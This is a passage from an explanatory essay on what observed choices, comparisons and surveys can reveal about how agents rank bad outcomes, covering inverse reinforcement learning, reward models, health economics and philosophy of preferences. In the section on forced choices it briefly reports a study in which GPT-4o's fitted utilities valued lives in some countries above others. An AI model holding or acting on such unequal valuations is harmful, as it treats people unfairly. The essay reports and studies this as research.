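For a single choice, the weight on a rare outcome is roughly proportional to its probability p, so the typical error in the estimate is about 1/√(np) units of noise. The new driver hurts someone about once in 22,000 trips. After a million trips, the observer would know how bad she thinks hurting someone is to within about 0.15 units of noise. Once she halves her noise, he would need about 22 billion trips to get equally close.

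### What every fitting reward agrees on

An observer who can't find the true reward function may still answer a question if every reward function that fits gives the same answer. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove this for differences in value between policies when the agent is softmax. Potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts, so the change cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's.

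The observer can therefore calculate the difference using rewards based only on how often the agent takes each action. The trainee takes the gate on 26% of trips and the track on 3.5%, and the natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −1.35 and −3.35. The logarithms differ by 2, so always taking the gate is 2 units of noise better for her than always taking the track. Her true totals, −1 and −3, also differ by 2. The observer doesn't need to see her follow either policy.

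Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the observer can predict what the agent would do if some actions were no longer available. If roadworks closed the main road, the trainee would take the gate on 88% of trips and the track on 12%. The true and shaped rewards both give these figures, even though only one of them makes a scraped van worse than a broken parcel. So the observer can learn how she ranks two bad trips as wholes, but not how much of each trip's badness comes from the outcome.

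These results hold only if actions have the same consequences as before and future rewards count for as much. Suppose that the trainee doesn't discount future rewards, and that a machine learns the shaped rewards from her but discounts each later step by a quarter. It will value the gate at 4 − 0.75 × 5 = 0.25, and prefer scraping the van to taking the main road. With her true rewards, it would value the gate at −0.75 and take the main road.

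The observer also can't tell how the trainee ranks different starting points. If she always starts where her employer sends her, her driving doesn't show whether she would rather start at the north depot or the south one. The potential of the starting state cancels only when the observer compares policies that start from the same depot.

Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showing that some predictions about changed environments are also the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices. The observer therefore has to check that a prediction is of this kind before relying on it.

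### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between imitating an agent and understanding what it wants. A reward inferred for imitation doesn't have to match the agent's real preferences, provided it helps a machine copy the behaviour, but one inferred for understanding should match them as closely as possible.

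The results above allow a finer division:

| What the observer wants to do | Effect of potential shaping | Effect of lowering the rewards for what a perfect agent avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the agent in the same environment | harmless | harmless |
| Compare two policies in the same environment | harmless | can mislead if either policy leads to an avoided outcome |
| Predict its choices when its favourite option is gone | harmless | can mislead |
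| Choose actions for it when they have new results | can mislead | can mislead |
| Say which of two outcomes is worse in itself | can mislead | can mislead |

When a reward function fits the perfect driver's choices, the observer can rely on it only to copy her, and even then he has to exclude functions, such as zero everywhere, that make other policies just as good as hers. With the trainee, he can also compare policies and predict what she will do when the main road is closed. But he still couldn't say whether she would mind a neighbour scraping her van in the car park more than a broken parcel, because he has only learned how she feels about a scrape she gets by driving through the gate.

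## What further evidence can settle the ranking?

Watching the trainee at one junction could never show whether she thought a scraped van (X) was worse than a broken parcel (Y), because she might also like or dislike driving through narrow gates. To find out, an observer could change the junction, watch other drivers, look at how people leave the places they use, or ask.

### Changing the environment

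Before the builders came, the trainee took the gate on 26% of trips and the main road on 70.5%, so the gate was worth 1 unit of noise less to her than the main road. Suppose the observer returns once the gate always breaks the parcel instead of scraping the van. The trainee now takes the gate on 4.5% of trips and the main road on 91%, so the gate is worth 3 units less. Turning towards the gate feels the same to her as before and the main road hasn't changed, so a broken parcel must be 2 units worse to her than a scraped van. The observer can now reject the shaped rewards, which rank the scraped van below the broken parcel.

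He still doesn't know how a scraped van compares with an uneventful trip, because she may like or dislike the gate itself, whatever lies behind it. To find out, he would need a third version of the junction, in which the gate does no damage.

Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for softmax agents. Choices observed in one environment leave one free number for every state. A second environment, with the same rewards but different results for the actions, supplies a second set of equations. If the results differ enough, any two reward functions that fit both environments differ only by a constant. The trainee's two junctions don't differ enough, because only one action had a new result. Cao and colleagues add that if the two environments give nearly the same equations, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the rewards. Observing two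 agents who share a reward function but discount the future differently can also be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant.

A second environment removes the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't make rare choices common. The new driver hurts someone once in 22,000 trips, and moving her to another town where she can nearly always deliver safely won't change that rate much.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies agents that make no mistakes and assumes that rewards depend only on the state. It first considers an observer who can build any environment. To compare two states, such as B and C, he builds an environment in which the agent can only stay in one or move to the other. One environment can hold many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure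 finds the worst. He then offers the agent, in every other state, a choice between staying there for good and a gamble between the best state and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent.

With 1,000 states, he needs 10 environments to find the best state and 10 to find the worst. With another 10, he can place every other state to within a thousandth of the distance between the best and the worst. For the original driver, a smashed parcel (B) would again turn out to be as bad as a 1% chance of hurting a pedestrian (C).

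This method can order every pair of outcomes because the observer can make the agent's favourite outcome unavailable. Amin and Singh consider this much control over the environment unrealistic. Testing a human driver this way would also be unethical, since it would require a road on which she must hit either a wall or a person. A simulator avoids the injuries, but the driver knows that nobody can be hurt, so she may not choose as she would on a real road.

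They therefore also considered an observer who can change the environment only by putting up walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square y, though a little less. The observer can wall off the short route so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent then goes to y, the observer learns that the agent values y and roughly how much.

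In tests on mazes of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. The best of many attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. When the observer chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error after 25 mazes averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. However, no square in these mazes had a reward below 0. Walling off an agent's favourite outcome reveals its second favourite, but revealing which of its worst outcomes is the very worst would require walling off everything better.

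An environment can also hide a ranking by tying two outcomes together, as slowing down did when it always cut both risks in the same proportion. In a town where every crash both breaks the parcel and hurts a pedestrian, the total penalty for a crash is the same for the original driver and the swapped driver, so the observer can't tell the drivers apart even by asking them to compare trips there.

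Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that this happens whenever a second environment allows comparisons that the first one doesn't cover. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken parcels and the number of injuries. Some change to the weights then has no effect on any comparison the first environment allows, just as swapping the driver's two losses has none. If it does affect a comparison in the second environment, a large enough change of that kind will reverse the preference there. Even unlimited feedback from the first environment cannot rule that change out.

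To see how common the problem is, researchers sampled 200 layouts of a six-square grid with two kinds of square, and worked out which rewards were consistent with all the optimal behaviour in each. The range of such rewards was narrow in some layouts and much wider in others, typically those with more grey squares.

They also designed a method that first picks informative environments, then picks what to show or ask in each. On small grids containing lava, the resulting rewards led to almost no regret in layouts the learner had never seen. This took 5.5 layouts on average with demonstrations and 12 with emergency stops, in which a person halts the agent partway. But the teacher in these tests already knew the true reward and the layouts used for teaching, so the method was passing on a known ranking, which is easier than discovering one.

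### Watching people who do worse

A careless courier's record can put an upper limit on how bad a smashed parcel is, which a perfect driver's record cannot. Suppose she smashes one parcel in 20, her carelessness saves no time, and someone who knows the job vouches that she loses at most 10 minutes' worth of utility per trip compared with the best possible driving. Then 0.05 times the loss from a smashed parcel is at most 10 minutes, so the loss is at most 200 minutes. If she has the same values as a driver whose precautions show that hurting someone is at least as bad as losing 5,000 minutes, the observer can conclude that both rank hurting someone as worse than smashing a parcel.

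Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). For each imperfect demonstrator, they find the reward functions under which that person falls short of the best policy by no more than a declared amount. They then keep only those that pass for every demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and is certain to shrink it if she spends enough time doing things that none of the others did and her declared shortfall is small enough. The condition can be strict. If the others have covered 1,000 combinations of state and action and she spends a tenth of her time on new ones, her declared shortfall has to be below 0.0001, on a scale where the rewards of all combinations add up to 1. With a larger shortfall, the set might still shrink, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

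Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A standard softmax method hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated what the demonstrators did most often as what they wanted.

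Avoided outcomes raise two difficulties. First, Kim and colleagues aim to find rewards under which a perfect agent's policy would be best, and the swapped driver's rewards pass that test on an ordinary delivery. A particular courier's mistakes may rule those rewards out, but this isn't guaranteed. Second, the declared shortfall is itself a judgement about values, because nobody can vouch that the courier loses at most 10 minutes per trip without already having a view on how bad smashed parcels are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

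Other methods learn from attempts that somebody has labelled as failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes one by Shiarlis and colleagues, which looks for a reward whose best policy resembles the successes and differs from the failures. This method needs both the labels and a list of the features that matter, according to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Such labels rank every failure below the successes but don't rank the failures against one another, since a smashed parcel and an injured pedestrian can both be labelled "failure". Kim and colleagues point to other methods that use demonstrations ranked from better to worse, and these could order two failures if somebody has ranked them.

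*Learning from Failures* (2025) proves that the feasible set shrinks if we require the reward function to separate certain pairs, which the paper calls failures, by a wider margin than other pairs. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the right reward function. If the driver thinks one outcome is slightly worse than another, and we require it to be much worse, we will rule out her real preferences.

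### What people leave intact

The state in which people leave their surroundings is also evidence of what they prefer. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice, who uses the room, forgot to tell the robot not to break it. But if Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken this one by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

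Their algorithm assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and that she makes softmax choices. For any set of weights, it calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it:

P(room | weights) = the sum of P(history | weights) over every history that ends with the room in this state.

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make this probability as high as possible. At each step, it calculates how to change the weights to make each possible history more likely, and averages these changes, giving more influence to the histories that best explain the room. Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to a multiple of the reward its designers gave it.

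Shah and colleagues tried this in five small simulated environments. The robot walked around the vase. It also avoided stepping on a moving toy train, without inferring that Alice cared where the train was on the track. When it found apples in a basket next to some apple trees, it started picking apples, although nobody had given it a task.

In the fourth environment, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the toy train running. If she valued batteries, this would show that she minded a stopped train more than a lost battery. The algorithm instead inferred that she wanted the train to run and also wanted fewer batteries, because the state of the room fits both explanations almost equally well. The robot still did the right thing and put the other battery in the train, but the state of a room may not show whether someone gave a thing up to prevent something worse or was glad to get rid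 of it.

In the fifth environment, the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that would have taken her past the vase and concluded that she might have been avoiding it.

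Even an intact vase in a busy spot gives only a lower limit on how much Alice would mind breaking it. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times, and walking through the vase would have saved her 1 unit of noise each time. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance of it still standing would be about 1 in 500,000. If breaking it were 10 units bad, the chance would be 99.9%, and if it were 20 units bad, almost exactly 100%. The observer can therefore be confident that she cares, but has almost no evidence on whether breaking the vase is 10 or 20 units bad. If a mirror next to the vase is also intact, he can't say which she would rather break. He could learn that if he found the mirror cracked in a way that must have saved the vase.

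The algorithm also depends on how long Alice has been using the room. If the robot assumes too short a time, it learns little about her. If it assumes too long, it still infers well what to avoid, but may conclude that she didn't want apples much, since she picked only two.

Shah and colleagues gave the robot full knowledge of how each environment worked and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the list with features that a program learns, and reconstructs what the person did by working backwards from the present. It still concludes that the state of the environment can't completely replace other information about the reward. People also care about some things they did nothing to create. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people badly want to keep.

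### Comparing bad outcomes directly

Asking the driver is the simplest way to find out whether she thinks B or C is worse. Larian and colleagues proved that comparisons between trips can reveal more than demonstrations, even with unlimited amounts of both. A demonstration shows only that the trip the driver chose is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, while a comparison can involve any two trips, including two bad ones.

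Demonstrations are more efficient than comparisons at first, because each one ranks the best trip against many alternatives at once. In one small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards more than the same number of comparisons did, but with 15 to 20 of each, comparisons did nearly as well. The trips being compared also have to differ in the outcomes being ranked. In the lava grids, randomly chosen pairs rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so many comparisons gave the learner no information about lava. Emergency stops worked better there, because people stopped the agent just before it stepped into the lava.

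People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so researchers usually fit their answers with the Bradley–Terry model. This is softmax choice between two items, where an item's score is its utility measured in units of noise. Researchers look for the scores that make the observed answers most likely, but such scores may not exist. Suppose we compare B and C only with A, and they always lose. Lowering B's score always makes its losses more likely, so its best score is minus infinity. The same is true of C, so we can't tell from the fit which of the two ranks lower.

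In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave the condition for finite scores. However we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. Put another way, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. If A never loses, the condition fails for the division between A and everything else. Comparing B with C can still settle their order:

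| Results of the comparisons | Which is worse, B or C? | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A beats each of them 10 times out of 10 | unknown | unknown |
| The same, and B beats C 10 times out of 10 | C | no finite estimate |
| The same, but B beats C 8 times out of 10 | C | ln(8/2) = 1.4 units |

In all three rows, the distance from A to either bad outcome has no finite estimate. To measure that distance, we would need someone to occasionally prefer a bad outcome to a safe delivery, or gambles or delays that make the choice less obvious.

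Software rarely reports minus infinity, because researchers usually stop the fitting early or penalise large scores. The resulting finite scores can be misleading. Suppose B (a smashed parcel) loses to A 100 times and C (an injured pedestrian) loses to A 10 times, only because B comes up more often. If we fix A's score at 0 and subtract half the square of each score from the log-likelihood as a penalty, B gets −3.4 and C gets −1.6. The fitted model then ranks a smashed parcel as worse than an injured pedestrian, though nobody ever compared the two.

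Developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, programs that score answers so that a language model can learn to give better ones. If most training pairs match a good answer with a poor one, the scores of the poor answers depend on these same accidents, or on how the reward model generalises from other examples. Tests of reward models often have the same gap. In most of *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark from 2025, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and passes if the good one scores highest. It could pass every time while ranking the bad ones at random.

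Kim and colleagues also tried their method on a small language model, with demonstrators that each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The trained model scored the right answer above an answer with at most one error 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method. This again tests the top of the ranking, so it doesn't show whether the model could tell a bad answer from a disastrous one.

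### Judging the outcome or the decision

Someone who compares two bad trips may not be comparing their outcomes. Suppose a person watches two video clips. In the first, a van slides on ice and the driver can't avoid hitting a pedestrian. In the second, a driver on a clear road throws a parcel against a wall. If asked which clip shows better driving, many people would choose the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, distinguish two models of what such answers mean. In the usual model, people add up the rewards within each clip. In the other, they judge each clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best the driver could have done from where it began. With the original driver's utilities, the clips compare as follows:

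| | Reward in the clip | Best possible from the start | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable injury | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Parcel thrown at a wall | −100 | 0 | 100 |

A person who judges by regret prefers the first clip. If we assume she was adding up rewards, we conclude that she thinks a broken parcel is worse than an injured pedestrian. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's preferences between clips better than total reward did.

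Such answers give us the optimal advantage of each action, which is its value minus the value of the best action available. This is the true reward after potential shaping, with the value of each state as its potential. If we learn the advantage exactly and use it as a reward, the best policies stay the same. Knox and colleagues suggest this may explain why the mistaken assumption has worked so well in practice. For example, they argue that the methods developers use to fine-tune chatbots make more sense if the learned scores are advantages. But an advantage doesn't show how bad an outcome is, because the best action has an advantage of zero even when disaster is unavoidable.

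The two models agree if both clips start from the same situation, run until nothing more can happen, and involve no chance. We should therefore show people the van on the ice, with the wall on one side and the pedestrian on the other, and ask which way it should go. Comparing a crash on one road with a crash on another is safe only if they understand that we are asking about the outcomes.

### Forced choices and states worse than death

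Researchers have also put such questions to language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes, and fitted the answers with a statistical model closely related to Bradley–Terry. Larger models tended to answer more consistently. The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in some countries well above lives in others.

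A forced choice gives a model no way to say that it is indifferent, so its answer may depend on the wording or on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders to cancel the effect of order. But a model that always picks the first option then ends up with a 50% split, just like a model that considers the outcomes equally bad. Even consistent answers don't establish that a model would act on them in a real task.

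For decades, health economists have asked people to rank bad outcomes, because health services need to compare treatments for very different illnesses. In a time trade-off survey, a person imagines living for ten years in some poor state of health and then dying. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be equally good. Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. If ten years in severe pain are as good as four healthy years, severe pain scores 0.4. If ten years without being able to walk are as good as seven healthy years, that state scores 0.7, so severe pain is the worse of the two.

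This method doesn't require anyone to compare the two states with each other, because the person compares each with healthy life. It assumes that each year counts as much as the next, which is the same kind of assumption we made about the driver's minutes of delay.

Some people say they would rather die at once than spend ten years in the worst states, so the interviewer needs another question for them. In an older version, the person chooses between dying now and spending 10 − x years in the bad state followed by x healthy years. If she is indifferent, the state's score V satisfies (10 − x)V + x = 0, so V = −x/(10 − x). Someone who needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones gives the state a score of −1, while someone who needs nine to make up for one gives it −9.

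A few people with answers like −9 would dominate any average, so researchers replaced these scores with −x/10, which turns −1 into −0.5 and −9 into −0.9. The order stays the same, but the second state is now less than twice as far below death as the first, rather than nine times as far. In a newer version, researchers add ten healthy years before the bad ones and ask people how many healthy years in total would be equally good. This allows scores down to −1 without rescaling, but it can't distinguish between states that people consider worse than that.

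The results depend on such details. Paul Dolan's 1997 analysis of a survey of about 3,000 people in Britain scored the worst state in a standard questionnaire at −0.594 and put about a third of the states below death. In 2018, Nancy Devlin and colleagues published scores for a revised questionnaire in England. The worst state scored −0.285, and only about one state in twenty was worse than death. The revision changed the worst level of mobility from "confined to bed" to "unable to walk about", but the interviewers also switched to the newer question about states worse than death, so we can't tell from these two surveys how much of the difference came from the wording.

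## Is there always a ranking to be found?

People's answers about bad outcomes can change with the wording of the question. Perhaps each person has a fixed ranking and some questions measure it badly, or perhaps there was no ranking to measure. We could ignore the second possibility so far because we gave the driver her utilities and then asked what an observer could learn about them. We can't assume that real drivers have such utilities.

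Nadia is a driver who has delivered every parcel safely. She has never had to choose between smashing a parcel (B) and hurting a pedestrian (C), or decide whether a precaution against either was worth the time. Whether she ranks B against C depends partly on what a preference is.

### Preferences as choices

Some economists and philosophers think that preferences are just patterns in what people choose. If they are right, Nadia doesn't rank B and C at all, even as equally bad, and an observer who finds no ranking hasn't missed anything. Beck (2024) argues against several recent defenses of this view in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*.

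The view is attractive because choices are most of the evidence economists have, and it saves them from having to infer something hidden. But it also stops them from explaining choices. If we say someone ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers it, we have only repeated that she chose it.

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman adds that economists need to know an agent's preferences among outcomes the agent can't choose between. To predict whether Darcy will propose to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, we need to know that he would rather she accepted than refused, although that choice is hers. Similarly, to predict how fast Nadia will drive past a school on a new route, we need to know how she feels about hurting a child, although she can't choose whether one runs out.

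### What she would choose

Defenders of the view can reply that Nadia considers C worse than B if she would always choose B when she had to pick one of them. This gives her a ranking without any actual choice, but it abandons the original aim of relying only on what we can observe, because hypothetical choices, as Hausman puts it, "can be predicted, but not observed".

We already accept facts of this kind about other things, such as that salt is soluble even if it stays in a dry jar forever. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, argues that preferences are dispositions too, though they depend on what the agent believes, and that different mechanisms can produce the same preference. In his example, Tony falls ill after eating pepperoni pizza and later refuses it three times, first because of a gut feeling, then because he remembers being ill, and then out of habit.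 All three refusals show the same preference. Likewise, Nadia could have a disposition to hit a wall instead of a child whether it came from reflex, thought or training.

Nadia's disposition is harder to identify if the situation would change her. Suppose she has never given any thought to hurting people, and the sight of a child ten metres ahead would make her care about it for the first time. She would then hit the wall, but it seems wrong to say that she ranked C below B all along. Similarly, a glass with a sensor that would toughen it the instant anything touched it would never break, but until something touches it, it is as fragile as any other glass. We call it fragile because of what it is like now. If we treat Nadia the same way, her state before the child appeared determines her ranking, and what she would do in an emergency is only evidence about that state.

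What she would choose may also depend on the circumstances. In a panic she might freeze and hit the child, while at a desk she would pick the wall without hesitation. Some philosophers favour the preferences a person would have after calm, careful thought with full information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that there seems to be no easy way to work out what these would be.

Even if we knew what an agent would choose from every pair of outcomes, the choices might not form a ranking. Guala gives the example of a hiring committee that compares three candidates two at a time. One member ranks them Smith, Jones, Brown; another ranks them Brown, Smith, Jones; and the third ranks them Jones, Brown, Smith. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. If a firm's directors voted this way on three kinds of accident, we could predict every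 vote, but none of the accidents would rank as the worst.

### A comparison in her head

Hausman thinks preferences are mental states. To prefer one thing to another is to judge it better, taking into account everything one considers relevant, and these judgements combine with beliefs to cause choices. On this view, Nadia could believe for her whole career that hurting someone is worse than breaking a parcel and never have to act on that judgement. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare such states to electrons, which physicists can't see either but accept because their theories depend on them.

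The three accounts can disagree about the same driver:

| What Nadia is like | Actual choices | What she would choose | Mental comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers C worse and would hit the wall | no ranking | C is worse | C is worse |
| Has never compared them but would hit the wall by reflex | no ranking | C is worse | no ranking |
| Considers C worse but would freeze and hit the child | no ranking | B is worse, unless freezing is a mistake | C is worse |

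The mental account fits the last driver best. Most of us would say she cared about the child and panicked. But the account also allows for a driver who has never compared the outcomes. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose argument Beck discusses, points out that people seldom seem to form such detailed comparisons before they act. Someone may drink coffee because she likes the taste, without first concluding that she prefers coffee on days with no important meeting and tea on days with one. Similarly, Nadia may avoid B because she dislikes breaking things and avoid C because she dislikes hurting people, without ever having weighed one dislike against the other.

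Beck thinks Thoma assumes too much about what a mental state has to be like to count as a preference. Beck offers functionalism as an alternative, on which a state counts as a preference because of the role it plays in producing behaviour. Nadia could then have a preference she has never put into words, though something in her would still have to play that role.

### Gaps in a ranking

Hurting a pedestrian and smashing an ordinary parcel are easy to compare once someone raises the question. But suppose the parcel contains the only photographs of a customer's late mother, and Nadia can save it only by running over a neighbour's dog. She thinks about it for an hour and still can't say which would be worse.

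She might just consider them equally bad. To check, we can make one outcome slightly better by supposing that one photograph would survive the crash. Nadia prefers losing all but one of the photographs to losing all of them, so if losing them all were exactly as bad as killing the dog, she should now prefer losing the photographs. If she still can't decide, she wasn't indifferent. Her preferences have a gap, which economists call incompleteness.

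No utility function can represent such a gap. If we treat "no preference" as "equally bad", then losing all the photographs and losing all but one each have the same utility as killing the dog. The two losses must then be equally bad, which Nadia denies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in an agent's ranking by whether and how she could close them. Sometimes she already has a complete ranking and would discover it by thinking harder. Sometimes she could close the gap in several ways, and nothing about her determines which. And sometimes she can't close it, because she can't compare the two losses on the same terms. Its examples include choosing between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances, and between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

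An observer would struggle to find a gap by watching choices, because people still choose when they have no preference. Suppose that in a simulator Nadia saves one photograph instead of none 99 times in 100, and chooses between the dog and all the photographs 50–50. When one photograph would survive even if she saved the dog, she saves the dog 55 times in 100. In the softmax model, saving a photograph is worth ln(99/1) = 4.6 units of noise to her, so she should save the dog 99 times in 100. Her choices don't show whether she has a gap or considers the two losses about equally bad but chooses much more noisily when she compares photographs with dogs than when she compares photographs with photographs.

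### Does a gap cost her anything?

Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some options, though someone who can't compare two options can't have a reason to choose one over the other. Many people in AI safety have made a stronger claim, known as a coherence argument, that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise it will throw away things it values. Such an agent would have no gaps in its ranking of outcomes.

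The argument works quite well against preferences that run in a circle. If someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, a trader can charge her a small fee for each swap until she is back where she started with less money. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a similar trap for gaps in preferences. Suppose Nadia is about to lose all but one of the photographs. She gets a chance to hit the dog instead and takes it, since she has no preference between the two. Then, before she reaches the dog, she gets a chance to lose all the photographs instead, and takes that too. She ends up losing every photograph when she could have saved one.

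But her preferences didn't force her to make either swap. She can avoid the trap by never accepting an outcome worse than one she has already turned down. After turning down the chance to save one photograph, she would refuse to lose them all and would hit the dog. If her preferences don't run in circles, she knows which swaps are coming, and she thinks ahead, this rule never makes her act against a preference, so she can keep her gap without losing anything by it.

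The theorems people cite in coherence arguments don't prove that an agent always has a ranking either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem gives a ranking that fits an agent's choices, but that doesn't mean the agent has it.

A different argument is that an agent with gaps in its ranking could do better by filling them. For example, a delivery firm might have two managers who can each veto any change of plan. Both would rather a parcel be one day late than two. Anna thinks a damaged parcel is worse than either delay, and Ben thinks it is better than either. So the firm as a whole has no preference between damage and either delay.

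Suppose 50 parcels are going to be two days late unless the firm uses a rough road that will damage them. Another 50 are going to be damaged unless the firm repacks them, which will make them a day late. Anna vetoes the rough road and Ben vetoes the repacking. If they agree in advance to give up both vetoes, they both gain:

| | Damaged | One day late | Two days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 50 | 0 | 50 |
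| Both give them up | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The firm now acts as if one day's delay is better than damage, and damage is better than two days' delay. If one situation were more common than the other, the managers could keep the average number of damaged parcels the same by drawing lots over whether to give up one of the vetoes. An agent with conflicting goals could make a similar deal with itself, or its designer could build one in.

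This is a good reason to expect fewer gaps in agents that can make binding plans, but the deal doesn't show that a ranking existed before it. Anna still thinks damage is worse than two days' delay. Which ranking the firm adopts depends on the problems it expects. If it could foresee them all, it could choose the better overall plan without ranking damage against delay.

The argument is also weakest for outcomes that an agent reliably avoids. The managers gain from their deal because they often have to choose between damage and delay. If a choice never comes up, an agent gains nothing by settling it in advance. Nadia may face a choice between a dog and a box of photographs once in a million trips, so she has almost no reason to decide now.

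### Avoiding things without ranking them

Most of this assumes that an agent weighs up how good or bad its options are. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains may often skip this step, and suggest that people and animals may instead learn directly what to do. Many neuroscientists think the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, represents the value of different goods on a single scale.

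One type of reinforcement learning has two parts. The "critic" learns how much reward to expect in each situation as a whole. The "actor" has a weight for each action, which it raises when the action turns out better than the critic expected and lowers when it turns out worse. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It has learned an optimal policy, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. If we took away the third action, the actor would have no basis for choosing among the others.

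A driver who learned in this way could become excellent at delivering parcels while forgetting whatever she had learned about the alternatives. If she had to hit either a wall or a pedestrian on the ice, she might hit either one. She would have no ranking in her head and no reliable tendency to choose one over the other.

Some experiments suggest that people learn partly in this way. Hayden and Niv describe one by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), in which people learned which of two options paid out more often, and separately which of two others penalised them less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the paying options and the better of the penalising ones, they tended to pick the penalising option, although it could only lead to losses and the other could only lead to gains. They seem to have learned which option to pick in each pair instead of how good each option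 was. An observer who inferred a ranking of the outcomes from this choice would get it backwards.

Other researchers think the evidence for stored values is strong. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) calls it broad and convergent. Hayden and Niv object that neurons often respond differently to an option depending on what else is available, but *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports that value-related neurons in monkeys keep the same code whatever the alternatives are. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) offered monkeys two juices one after the other. A weak electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex during the second offer made the monkeys' choices more erratic but did not change the relative value they placed on the two juices. The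 same current during the first offer had no such effect. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region helps to compare values.

In rats, however, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) found that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex didn't directly drive choices. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) warns that brain activity can correlate with value even in someone who uses a rule of thumb, such as comparing options only on the feature that varies most.

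The monkeys chose between juices they liked and often picked. Even if their brains stored a value for each juice, a driver's brain might not store one for every disaster she has always avoided. Hayden and Niv also accept that brains can probably work out values when they need to. So Nadia might have no ranking until she needs one and works it out.

### Answers made on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that this is how preferences usually work. If people had fixed values, different ways of measuring them would agree. Often the measurements don't, so Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct a preference when someone asks for it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point about decisions: "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights". When Nadia decides between the dog and the photographs, she may be settling how much each matters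 instead of finding out. Her decision can also affect later ones. Hayden and Niv note that getting people to choose an item can make them prefer it afterwards.

An agent that constructs its answer when asked can still answer consistently. A calculator doesn't store the product of 17 and 24, but it gives 408 every time. Guala argues that behavioural economists have challenged assumptions about what people's preferences look like without giving up the idea that preferences are dispositions. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and weigh losses more heavily. If we know the starting point, we can still predict how someone will choose.

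How much of a ranking a person has may therefore depend on how consistent her answers are. If we asked Nadia about B and C in a questionnaire, in a simulator and over dinner, she would almost certainly say each time that hurting a pedestrian is worse, so we can reasonably say she had that ranking before we asked. But if her answer about the dog changes whenever we change the question, we have no reason to call one of her answers the true one.

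### Preferences as a stance

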